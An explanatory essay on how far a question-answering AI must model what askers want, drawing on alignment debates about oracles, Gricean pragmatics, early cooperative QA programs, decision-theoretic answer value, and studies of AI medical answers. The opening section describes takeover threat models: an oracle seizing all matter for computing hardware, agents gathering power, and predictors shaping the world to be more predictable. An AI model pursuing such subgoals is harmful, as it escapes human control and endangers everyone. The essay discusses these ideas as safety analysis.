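# What a question-answering AI must understand about human desires to answer correctly

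## What a question-answering AI is, and where human desires enter

A question-answering AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only through people reading its answers and acting on them. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, call a very capable system of this kind an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about oracles took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2026, people routinely use weaker systems of a similar kind, such as chat assistants and search engines, to answer questions about homework, tax and illness. Many of these systems now also run code or operate other software for the user. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on systems that plan and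 act by themselves.

Alignment writers have disagreed since at least 2008 about how much a system must understand about what people want before it can answer their questions correctly. The boiling point of water at sea level is the same whoever asks, but the correct answers to most questions depend more on what the asker wants.

A related idea is tool AI, which computes and displays information or plans for a person to use, whereas an agent carries out the plans itself. The name comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the research organisation where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In a passage that a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and then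 shows the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent could run the same calculation but would then drive the car.

An oracle is a system that outputs only answers. Karnofsky calls a system a tool if no overarching want drives its output, and he complained that other writers pictured the oracle as an agent locked in a box. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* allows both possibilities. In Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle may be a tool that is not at all agent-like or a rational agent that can act only by answering, and a pocket calculator already counts as a very narrow oracle. Bostrom calls a system that carries out a command and waits for the next one a genie, and one that pursues its objectives in the world without waiting a sovereign.

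An AI that only answers questions is appealing because an agent needs a goal, and people are bad at writing goals down. Bengio and colleagues think it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They also expect that even a harmless-looking goal would give a capable agent reason to protect itself and gather power, since both help with almost any goal. A system that only reports what is true seems to avoid these problems, because it has no goal that could go wrong and nobody has to teach it human values. The facts of chemistry, for example, don't depend on those values. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes the hope as building systems that "want nothing of their own".

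### Yudkowsky's reply: an answer is a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky had heard many people propose that an AI confined to answering questions would not have to be "Friendly", his word for having good values, because it would not need any goals. He argued against this idea in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008).

His reply starts from the number of things a system could output. A message of a hundred characters, using only the alphabet and the space, can take about 10^143 forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, most of the readable ones are false or irrelevant, and good answers to a hard question are a tiny fraction of the rest. (The arithmetic is only an illustration; Yudkowsky's own comparison is with random arrangements of the computer's memory.) To reach a good answer reliably, a process has to steer toward it, which requires some standard for telling better answers from worse ones. It also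 has to steer by some standard when choosing which information to gather, what to keep of it, which line of reasoning to try and, in a system that improves itself, which changes to make to its own code. Yudkowsky allows that one may quibble over calling this a goal, but the pressure toward a narrow target has to be there whatever it is called.

He thinks it seems otherwise because people imagine the machine from their own experience. When somebody asks for the time and you say 7:30, it doesn't feel as if you wanted anything. But to answer, you turned your head, a skill you learned as an infant, and looked at a watch you had bought, while your well-tuned brain did a great deal of work you didn't notice.

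A goal of answering well can be dangerous because it brings subgoals, such as acquiring information and finding more efficient methods. LessWrong describes an extreme case in which an oracle could answer some question more accurately by first converting all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. The obvious fix is a rule that the system must affect the world only through its answers. Yudkowsky points out that no physical computer can obey this rule, because its moving electrons and spinning hard drive exert a very faint pull on everything nearby. If the rule assigns an infinite penalty to any such effect, every option gets that penalty and the rule can no longer rank them.

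The designers obviously meant effects that matter, and answers of the kind they had in mind. This is where human desires come in. Written out in full, the instruction tells the system to do nothing to the outside world except by answering the programmers' questions "the way the programmers meant them". Yudkowsky says that last phrase "isn't a natural category", meaning a grouping that any mind would arrive at by studying the world, as chemists arrived at the elements. Which effects of a sentence count as intended depends on what certain people wanted, not on physics, so a system can find out only by learning about those people. Yudkowsky claims that building an oracle that works as its designers picture it is a large part of the problem they hoped to skip, and for some questions the whole of it. He doesn't claim that nobody could build one.

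### Subtasks without goals

Readers objected in the comments. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, described a machine that takes in data, updates an enormous probability distribution and halts. He likened it to GZIP, a file-compression program, running on an absurdly large computer, and argued that it wouldn't want anything, including to compute more accurately. Yudkowsky answered that a really strong predictor might search through arbitrary programs for ones that predict well, and that a program it found could itself contain a dangerous AI. Legg said he meant a simpler statistical method without such an open-ended search, and granted that it might fall short of a true oracle. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, and said that if it couldn't, it was well short of what he meant.

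A later commenter objected to the word "goal." A toaster toasts because it can't do anything else. From the outside, a device that can only do one job looks just like a general problem-solver whose goal restricts it to that job. Complexity doesn't help much in telling them apart, since Google's search engine is complex and still only searches. They differ in how they work inside. A system with no goals won't generate subgoals, dangerous or otherwise. On this view, a powerful answering system does nothing by default. When somebody asks a question, it runs subtasks that end once it has answered.

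Yudkowsky seems right that an answering system needs a standard of success, but he doesn't show that every such standard makes the system act as if it had an ambition. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16*, gives the example of a tool that takes your plan and describes its major consequences. This tool must also find one of the rare apt outputs in a huge space of possible ones, but it selects outputs for how accurately they describe the consequences, not for their effects on the world.

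Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since developed this idea in far more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor receives a context and a statement that is either true or false, and returns a probability. They call it disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions. Training uses a fixed body of data, and nothing that happens after someone uses a prediction feeds back to reward or select the predictor that made it. This is their answer to the objection that accuracy is a goal like any other, so a capable predictor might learn to make the world easier to predict. The paper's main theorem caps the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and C is the factor by which training could inflate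 that share by accident. They argue that both are small but have not measured either. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the step that turns raw text into suitable data exists so far only as a list of requirements.

If all of this works, the need to understand people moves to another part of the system. The predictor handles only statements with a definite truth value, so a sentence like "Red is the best color" enters the data as a record that somebody said it. A separate layer of code withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the estimated risk of certain harms by more than a set amount. Someone still has to turn the user's question into a statement the predictor can handle and specify which harms count.

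An exchange under Yudkowsky's essay reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. One commenter compared an oracle that solves protein-folding problems with a room of scientists who give the same answers, and asked why anybody should fear only the oracle. The reply was that a scientist who noticed a result was dangerous might not develop it, while a machine might lack that restraint.

### Words for what people mean and want

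"What people want" covers several different things, and an answer can serve one of them and miss another.

Literal meaning is what the words say, regardless of why someone said them. If a guest making tea calls out, "Is there any milk?" and the fridge holds a carton that went sour last week, "yes" is a literal answer. It is true of the question's words, whatever the guest wanted to know. The intended question is whether the house has milk fit to put in tea, because that is what the guest wanted to find out, even though the question didn't mention tea.

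A preference ranks options, and is often inferred from what people choose. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, calls preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. Someone who opens a gossip site every night instead of reading a novel reveals a preference for gossip. Gabriel distrusts revealed preferences as a guide for AI, partly because people prefer things that harm them and partly because behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people have faced. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same criticism of clicks, which may neither benefit people nor reflect what they value.

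An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly. For example, a diner with a peanut allergy might order the noodles without knowing that the sauce contains peanuts, but her informed preference would be for a dish without peanuts.

Values underlie preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) starts from the intuition that values are what people really care about, while preferences depend on their current understanding of the options. A father turns down overtime to watch his daughter play football because he values being there for her. If rain stops the match, he may take the overtime, though his value hasn't changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that because people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, preferences are evidence about values and should not be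 the target of alignment themselves.

A system could identify the guest's intention exactly while knowing nothing about the guest's values. Helping the diner takes more than identifying her intention, because she didn't ask about what she most needs to hear.

### "Is this medicine safe for me?"

Human desires affect what a question means, can be part of what it asks about, and affect which answer the AI should choose. All three apply, for example, when a person holding a packet of older-style hay-fever tablets, which often cause drowsiness, types "Is this medicine safe for me?"

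The system first has to determine what the person is asking. If "safe" means free of any possible harm, no medicine is safe, but that is not what the person wants to know. The person may be about to drive to work, may have had two glasses of wine, may be pregnant, or may already take something for glaucoma. The wording is the same in each case, but the intended question and the relevant facts differ. A system can also assume too much, an error called over-reading. For example, if it guesses that the person has been drinking and warns a teetotaller with glaucoma about alcohol, it has answered a question the person did not ask.

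Now suppose we've settled that the question is about a healthy adult taking one tablet tonight, with no other drugs and no alcohol. We can learn the chance of drowsiness from pharmacology, but not whether that chance is acceptable. Drowsiness doesn't matter to somebody going to bed, but it may rule the tablet out for a lorry driver who starts at dawn, unless the sneezing is so bad that driving with it is worse. "Safe for me" means something like "with risks that I would accept for this benefit", so the true answer depends partly on the person's preferences, or on their informed preferences if they don't know that the drowsiness can last into the next morning. A system that knew all the chemistry and understood the sentence perfectly would still need to know those preferences to answer correctly.

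Even with the premise, the system can choose among many true answers. It could reply "Yes, for most adults." It could print the whole leaflet, with every side effect that anyone has reported. It could say yes and add a warning not to drive until the person knows how the tablet affects them. The leaflet may scare someone off a tablet that would have helped them, and the bare "yes" may lead them to drive when it isn't safe. The system therefore needs an answer criterion, a standard by which it ranks possible answers and picks one. Because all of these replies are accurate, that criterion must include more than accuracy.

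Heitzig describes a case where several different answers would each be accurate. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, money and effort fall away and 0.1 turns out correct. If it announces 0.9, the confidence helps the company succeed and 0.9 turns out correct. An answer of 0.8 would also hold, though precariously. The founder's question gives the oracle no grounds for choosing among these numbers, yet its choice affects her company's chances. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities fixed in advance by a mathematical rule, which leaves it no choice to make. This doesn't tell the founder which number to plan around, and how useful a range is to her depends on why she asked.

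## Working out what the questioner wants to know

People usually don't say why they are asking a question. Listeners infer the reason so routinely that askers assume the answerer has done so, and they interpret the answer on that assumption. An answerer who ignores the reason can therefore give the asker a false belief without saying anything false.

### What a hearer adds to an answer

The standard account of this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his example, a driver standing beside a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has said only that the garage exists, but he'll set off for it, because her reply would be irrelevant unless she thought the garage was open, or at least might be, and had petrol to sell. If she knows it closed an hour ago, her reply is true but will send him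 there for nothing.

Grice treats conversation as a joint activity, like mending a car together. Each person expects the other to contribute what their shared purpose requires at that moment. He calls this the cooperative principle and divides it into maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and perhaps no more, though he has doubts about the second part. They should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, and they should be relevant and clear. He uses the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the words themselves.

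A hearer can work out an implicature by reasoning. When the passer-by mentions a garage, the driver has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, and she would be cooperating only if she thought the garage might be open. She knows he can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop him thinking that the garage might be open. So she means him to think it, or is at least willing to let him. This reasoning requires background knowledge as well as language, since someone who didn't know that garages close couldn't follow it.

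Hearers also assume that an answer is complete. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one wants to visit a friend there. He asks where the friend lives and gets the reply "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know this is too vague to plan a route with. He concludes that his companion doesn't know which town, since a cooperative person who knew would have named it. If she does know, her answer has misled him.

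Checking whether an answer is true won't catch this, because a speaker can say something true while implying something false. She can cancel the implication by adding a few words, as the passer-by could have done with "but it may be shut." In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker's wording hints at some doubt about whether he is seeing something red, and he removes the hint by saying he doesn't mean to suggest any.

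In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had one himself, when he had once kept a personal account in Geneva. The Court threw out his perjury conviction and said the lawyer should have pressed him. That may be a fair rule for a courtroom, where a hostile lawyer is paid to notice what a witness leaves out, but someone asking whether a hay-fever tablet is safe isn't checking the answer for omissions.

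### Early programs that modelled the asker

Around 1980, several researchers tried to build this kind of inference into computers. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the observation that users expect a question-answering system to respond to goals and plans they haven't stated.

James Allen and Raymond Perrault worked on a program that plays the clerk at a railway information booth. It treats a question as an action in the questioner's plan. The program infers the plan from the question, looks for obstacles (goals in the plan that the traveller can't easily achieve without help), and builds a reply that deals with them. *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (Allen and Perrault, 1979) goes through the steps for "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?"

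1. Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. Somebody who wants to know whether a thing is true may well want it to be true. So the traveller wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk can only tell her the time if he knows it, and somebody who wants the precondition of an action plausibly wants the action. So she wants him to tell her.
4. Somebody who wants an action plausibly wants its effect. So she wants to know the departure time herself.

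The reply "Yes, at 3:15" deals with both the literal question and the wish behind it. None of these inference rules is logically valid. A man who asks whether his boiler has leaked isn't hoping that it has, so Allen and Perrault also allow the inference that he hopes it hasn't. The program therefore scores the possible readings by rules of thumb. One of these lowers the score of any reading in which a person is trying to bring about something they believe is already true. If the traveller already knows that the clerk knows the timetable, she probably isn't asking whether he does.

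When a traveller asks a station clerk "Do you know when the train leaves?", the clerk can arrive at the same reply in two ways. He may work out by himself that she wants the time and decide to be helpful, or he may recognise that she meant him to work it out. Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, distinguish these cases by giving each rule a second form, about what the speaker wants the hearer to recognise. The distinction matters when the clerk can't help. "No" is a complete reply if she only asked whether he knows, but if she was asking for the time, he should also explain why he can't give it. Sometimes the literal reading is right. A parent leaving a child at the station may ask the child the same question and want only a yes.

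The same two researchers carry the reasoning further in *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980). A traveller asks when the train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk replies that it leaves at 3:15 from gate 7. She didn't ask about the gate, but she probably wants the departure time so that she can board. To board, she must also be in the right place, and nothing suggests that she knows where the train is. The clerk tells her the gate because not knowing it could keep her from boarding. The program limits the guesswork by assuming that people come to the booth either to board a train or to meet one.

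A question also reveals some of the asker's beliefs. Suppose somebody types "How many French students failed CSE121 last term?" into a university database that contains no French students. The answer "None" is true, but *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) points out that the user will take it as confirmation that there are French students, and may conclude that they do rather well in a difficult course.

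*Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982) describes CO-OP, a system Jerrold Kaplan built to prevent this. It looks for false presuppositions, the mistaken things that a question takes for granted. Kaplan infers what the user believes from the possible answers. Here they are numbers, and every number except zero requires that some French students exist. A user who thought there were none would already know the answer and have no reason to ask. When a search comes back empty, CO-OP checks whether some smaller part of the query, such as the set of French students, is empty too. If so, it prints "I don't know of any French students" instead of "None." This is much easier to get right than guessing at plans, because it requires only the structure of the question and a few more database searches, not a theory of why the person asked.

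Joshi and colleagues turn the idea into a general requirement by extending Grice's rule that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. They also require speakers to block any false conclusion that a planned answer may lead the hearer to draw. Suppose someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but unlike most associate professors, he doesn't have tenure. If the system only says "yes," the questioner will assume he has tenure unless she has a reason not to. Before replying, the system can make the same inference, find that it conflicts with its records, and answer "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

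An instruction can mislead in the same way. Someone using an old mail program asks how to get out of it. He can press the return key, but only because he has read all the messages he selected. Typing QUIT always works. If the system tells him only about the return key, he'll try it another day and get stuck.

No system can check every conclusion a reader might draw, so Joshi and colleagues have it check only those it can test against the facts it has already picked out to answer the question. They admit that some false conclusions will go unchecked. The limit reduces the work, but the system can miss the conclusion that matters most. For example, a system that looked up only a tablet's side effects could miss the drug's effect on someone with glaucoma.

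*Living Up to Expectations*, a companion report by the same three researchers, covers questions about how to achieve something and separates the goal a question states from the goal the asker intends to reach. For example, a student asks late in the term whether she can drop a course. The deadline has passed, so "no" is true. Her stated goal is to be out of the course, but her intended goal is to avoid failing it. She expects her adviser to mention any other way he knows to do that, so if he says only "no," she will conclude that there isn't one. If she could switch to auditing the course, he has to say so. If she could still drop it, but doing so would put "withdrew while failing" on her record, a plain "yes" would mislead her just as badly.

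An answer can mislead the asker even if it gives better advice than they requested. Suppose a driver asks how to get to Marsh Creek on the Expressway, and the expert knows a faster road. If the expert gives directions for the faster road without saying so, the driver will think they are for the Expressway.

The report explains that this kind of silence is worse than leaving out the gate because it creates a false belief. The student who hears only "no" wrongly believes that she is out of options. A traveller who hears only the departure time is missing something useful, but she won't conclude that the train has no gate.

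These papers say much more about what to do with a person's goal than about how to find it. *Living Up to Expectations* assumes that the system can infer the intended goal. *Preventing False Inferences* assumes the same for its student and, for simplicity, also assumes that only one reading of her situation is possible.

### What a fact is worth to the person asking

A system can't determine which facts matter most from a rule to remove obstacles and block false conclusions. In *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems*, Robert van Rooij (2003) proposed a way to quantify how much each fact matters, to explain why the same question can require different amounts of detail. A tourist who asks where she can buy an Italian newspaper needs one shop, while someone studying how such papers are distributed needs a list.

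Van Rooij starts from the asker's decision problem, the choice she faces. It consists of the acts open to her, the ways the world might be, and how good each act would be in each case. The expected utility of an act is how good it would be on average, weighting each case by its probability. The value of a fact F is then:

value of F = (expected utility, given F, of the best act) − (expected utility, given F, of the act she would otherwise have chosen)

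Suppose a walker asks, "Is there a café on Mill Street?" She thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists and, if it does, an 80% chance that it's open. Walking there is worth 10 to her if she finds an open café and −5 if she doesn't, while staying where she is has a value of 0. Before she gets an answer, the chance of an open café is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so walking has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. That is better than staying, so she would go.

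| What she learns | Expected value of walking | Best act | Value of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a café | 7 | walk | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| There is a café, and it is open | 10 | walk | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| There is no café | −5 | stay | 0 − (−5) = 5 |
| There is a café, but it is closed today | −5 | stay | 0 − (−5) = 5 |

The answer "yes" is worth nothing to her, because she was going to walk anyway. Telling her that the café is closed today is worth 5, even though she didn't ask, because it saves her the trip. Her question was still sensible, because there was an even chance that the answer would be "no", which is also worth 5. Before she knew the answer, asking was therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

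Both terms in the formula must take the new fact into account. If we only compared her prospects before and after the answer, "yes" would score 7 − 1 = 6 and the closure would score 0 − 1 = −1. A system that used this score to choose what to tell people would pass on good news that changes nothing and keep quiet about the closure.

If the walker has a bad knee, a pointless trip is worth −10 to her instead of −5. Walking then has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so without an answer she would stay put. "Yes" raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so she goes. If the café is closed, she ends up at −10, worse off than if nobody had answered her.

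This case also shows that a system can't safely score facts one at a time. Telling her that the café is closed is worth 0 if she still plans to stay put, because it wouldn't change that plan. It is worth 10 once she has heard "yes" and decided to walk. A system that knows the café is closed has to compare whole replies by what she would do after each one.

The arithmetic is easy, but getting the numbers is hard. People don't state probabilities and utilities when they ask about a café, so the answerer has to estimate them from the question, the situation and what people generally want.

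### How people answer

People seem to make such estimates without trying. To test this for *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark had callers telephone local businesses, ask one short question and record the reply. The people who answered didn't know they were in an experiment. Some callers asked liquor stores whether a bottle of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than five dollars. When the caller first said "I want to buy some bourbon," merchants tended to give the exact price. When the caller first said "I've got $5 to spend," more of them gave a plain yes or no, which was all that caller needed.

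Clark found a similar pattern when callers asked restaurants about payment. Staff often also named the cards they accepted when asked about credit cards in general, but were more likely to answer only the question when asked about American Express. These replies are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers would be because they came from people doing their ordinary jobs. But shopkeepers also have their own reason to volunteer information, since they want the sale.

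In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling the Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) had people stop strangers in the street and ask for the time. Nearly everyone with an analogue watch rounded to the nearest five minutes, and so did more than half of those with a digital watch, who could have just read out the exact minute. Far fewer people rounded when the asker first mentioned that his own watch wasn't working properly, since a person setting a watch needs the exact minute. Most people therefore gave a slightly inaccurate answer unless they had reason to think the asker needed precision.

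Hawkins, Stuhlmüller, Degen and Goodman (2015) tried to explain such results in *Why Do You Ask?* with a probabilistic model of speakers and listeners. It builds on the "rational speech act" model that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, which expresses Grice's reasoning as arithmetic. Suppose a parent asks a babysitter whether the children ate their dinner, and the babysitter replies, "Some of them did." Assume that either all or only some of them ate, and that both were equally likely before the reply.

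- A purely literal listener learns nothing from "some", which is true in both cases, so she stays at 50%. "All" would make her certain.
- A speaker chooses words according to how well they would lead that literal listener to the truth. If all the children ate, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 0.5, so he says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If only some ate, "all" is false and he always says "some."
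- A listener who knows that speakers behave this way works backwards. The chance that not all of them ate is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

A babysitter who says "some of the children ate" when all of them did has told the truth but left the parent 75% confident that not all of them ate. In the general model, the probability that a speaker says u when the world is in state w is proportional to exp(α × [log L(w | u) − cost(u)]). L(w | u) is the probability a literal listener assigns to w after hearing u, cost(u) is the effort of saying u, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The babysitter example uses α = 1 and cost(u) = 0.

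Hawkins and colleagues add an answerer who treats the question as evidence about the asker's goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given a question is proportional to how common the goal is, multiplied by the probability that someone with that goal would ask that question.

A simplified version of the bourbon calls, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose that 90% of callers who say they want bourbon would like to know the exact price, and 10% only want to know whether five dollars is enough. Callers who want the price usually just ask for it, so they choose Clark's roundabout question 10% of the time, while the others choose it 60% of the time. The weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the probability that the caller wants the price is 0.09 / 0.15, or 60%. A reply earns 1 point if it tells the caller what they want to know, and loses 0.2 for the effort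 of adding the price. A bare "no" then scores 0.4 on average, and "no" with the price scores 0.8.

If the caller has mentioned having five dollars to spend, the starting proportions reverse, and the chance that the caller wants the exact price falls to about 2%. The bare "no" now scores 0.98, while the longer reply still scores 0.8. With α at 5, the model predicts that 88% of merchants will volunteer the price to the first caller and 29% to the second. Clark found a difference in the same direction, but the exact percentages mean nothing because the inputs are invented.

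Hawkins and colleagues showed that their answerer models reproduce this kind of effect. They also ran a game in which players had to find a hidden object but could ask only a limited set of questions, so a question might not name the object they wanted. Helpers used the question as a clue to what the player wanted and chose informative answers accordingly. Simpler models that lacked this reasoning about goals could not account for some of the data. But helpers knew the possible goals from the rules of the game, and an answerer in ordinary life often lacks that knowledge.

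*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke, Hawkins and Goodman, 2023) used everyday scenes instead. In one, a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has none. People tended to offer the closest substitute, iced coffee, rather than list every drink. In a second study, people offered different things depending on what the asker needed the item for. Most of the language models the team tested were worse at this and added irrelevant information. *Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) brings the model closer to van Rooij's measure. Its answerer infers the decision the asker probably faces and favours replies that would help the asker make it well.

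### Where the inference breaks down

A railway clerk has two likely purposes to choose between, but most answerers have many more. Somebody who asks about the café on Mill Street may be hungry, meeting a friend there, or thinking of opening a rival. Grice noticed that speakers face the same difficulty, since they often pass on information without knowing what the hearer will use it for, and the list of things a remark might imply can be open-ended.

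Sometimes one extra fact covers most of the possibilities. "Yes, but it's closed today" helps the hungry walker and takes the rival only a second to read. When no single fact is enough, the system can guess, cover every case, or ask. Suppose two purposes are equally likely, and a reply is worth 10 if it fits the right one and 0 if it doesn't. Covering both makes the reply longer to read, which subtracts 3, and asking first subtracts 1. Guessing is then worth 5 on average, covering both is worth 7, and asking is worth 9. If one purpose is 95% likely, guessing is worth 9.5 and the system should just answer. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a system shouldn't always guess or always ask.

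Surplus information takes up the reader's time, and Grice warns that it can also mislead, because hearers assume the answerer had a reason for including it. If a walker asks about a café and hears that it has passed its hygiene inspection, she may wonder what happened before the inspection.

The early programs also assumed that the asker and the answerer agree about what actions achieve. *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering* argues that this assumption is too strong and often makes both the inference and the conversation fail. For example, someone who asks a pharmacist which antibiotic is best for a cold has a plan that won't work, because antibiotics don't affect viruses. A program that assumes the customer knows this won't find any sensible plan behind the question. To answer well, it has to identify the customer's mistaken belief and correct it.

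McRoy and Hirst (1993) trace misunderstandings to such differences in beliefs and goals. A speaker can prevent some of them by correcting a misconception or adding a clarifying detail, but others still occur, so both sides need to notice when a reply doesn't fit what they expected and repair the misunderstanding. If the traveller frowns at "gate 7" and says she is meeting somebody off the train, the clerk can try again, which a system that stops after one answer cannot do.

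An inference can also be correct but unwelcome. An employee asks the company's assistant how long she must have worked there to qualify for maternity pay. She is most likely pregnant or hoping to be, and a system built to remove obstacles might congratulate her and list the forms she will need. She may not have told anyone yet, and her manager may be able to see the screen. She may have asked in general terms to keep her situation private, but the speaker-listener model treats her wording as evidence of what she wanted to hide.

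Perrault and Allen's distinction helps with this. The employee meant the assistant to recognise that she wanted to know the rule, but not why. The assistant can still use its guess about her reason to decide what to include, such as the deadline for giving notice, as long as it presents this as part of the rule for everyone and doesn't mention a pregnancy.

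## How often current systems misread a questioner, and what helps

Search engines now write answers to many medical questions. The engine finds web pages, and a language model (a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it) summarises them with citations that readers can check. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that such a summary can mislead a patient even if every line is accurate, because it answers the query literally and ignores the patient's likely reason for asking.

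The researchers entered 178 queries into Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. For 39 of them, they took 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial and entered each once by name and twice as a request for its symptoms. In the other 139, they asked why one of 28 procedures, such as breast biopsy or mesh hernia surgery, was safe, why it was dangerous or what complications it had. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to check the answers for particular omissions, and spot-checked its labels.

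When the query was just the name of a disputed diagnosis, every answer from Google and Perplexity mentioned the dispute. When the query asked for the diagnosis's symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did. Both products could evidently find the dispute, but whether they mentioned it depended on the wording. Someone who asks for the symptoms of a condition takes for granted that it exists. Kaplan's CO-OP program was already checking database queries for false presuppositions in 1982.

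The answers about complications rarely put the risks in proportion. Only 4% of Google's and 5% of Perplexity's gave any statistics, and only 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits, even where the cited pages stressed them. Asking why a procedure is safe also produced very different sources from asking why it is dangerous, so a hopeful patient and a worried one would each have their view confirmed. The average overlap (pages cited in both answers, divided by pages cited in either) was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, or about three and five shared pages if each answer cited ten.

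One query in the study was "most common cancer millennial". Google listed the cancers most overrepresented among millennials compared with other generations, when the person probably wanted to know which cancers millennials get most often. These lists can be quite different. Suppose one cancer affects 2 in 100,000 millennials and 1 in 100,000 people in earlier generations, while another affects 30 in 100,000 of both. The first is twice as common as it used to be, but a millennial is fifteen times as likely to get the second. Another query was about common failures of mesh hernia surgery. The answer was a long list of the most likely failures, with no figures for how often they happen, so a patient could easily conclude that the operation usually goes wrong.

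The researchers generated most of the study's queries from templates, with advice from doctors, and didn't measure what patients concluded from the answers. Perplexity was running on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, so the percentages describe older systems. But better sources alone wouldn't fix the problem, since the engines left out facts on the pages they cited. That matters for newer products with a similar design, such as the models OpenAI began offering in November 2026, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

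Some people would say that the engines answered correctly, because a patient who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and adding them would patronise her and clutter the page. Wong and colleagues reply that people searching for health information tend to look for what they already believe, even when they know a fair amount about health, and that researchers and clinicians have specialised tools. This reply is more convincing for some omissions than for others. Saying that doctors dispute a diagnosis takes one sentence, and somebody looking up its symptoms may well not know about the dispute. A paragraph on the benefits of surgery is harder to justify for a patient who has already agreed to it.

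### What users leave out

A search query gives the system very little information. In a conversation, users can explain their situation, but they may not know which parts of it matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

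Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants consulted the same models, the models named one in 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had about 1.8 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

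Information that users left out directly explains at most about 26 of the 60 percentage points lost. The models lost roughly 26 points between reading the full scenario and talking to a person about it. At least another 34 points were lost afterward because participants didn't report a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Missing information may have contributed to this second loss if it made the model's correct suggestions harder to pick out. That is possible, since the models named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only about a third of them were correct.

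Users were responsible for only some of the 26 points. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. In the other 9, the user never filled the gap. Nine of 30 is about the right proportion to explain most of the 26 points, but 30 conversations are too few to be confident. The models also misread messages. In two cases they expanded on a single term that had little to do with the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the models rightly sent one to emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

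Bean and colleagues collected these conversations between August and October 2024, so all three models are old by now. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users will do any better. A doctor asks about symptoms a patient hasn't mentioned, because the patient may not know they matter, and knowing more medicine helps a model with this only if it also asks.

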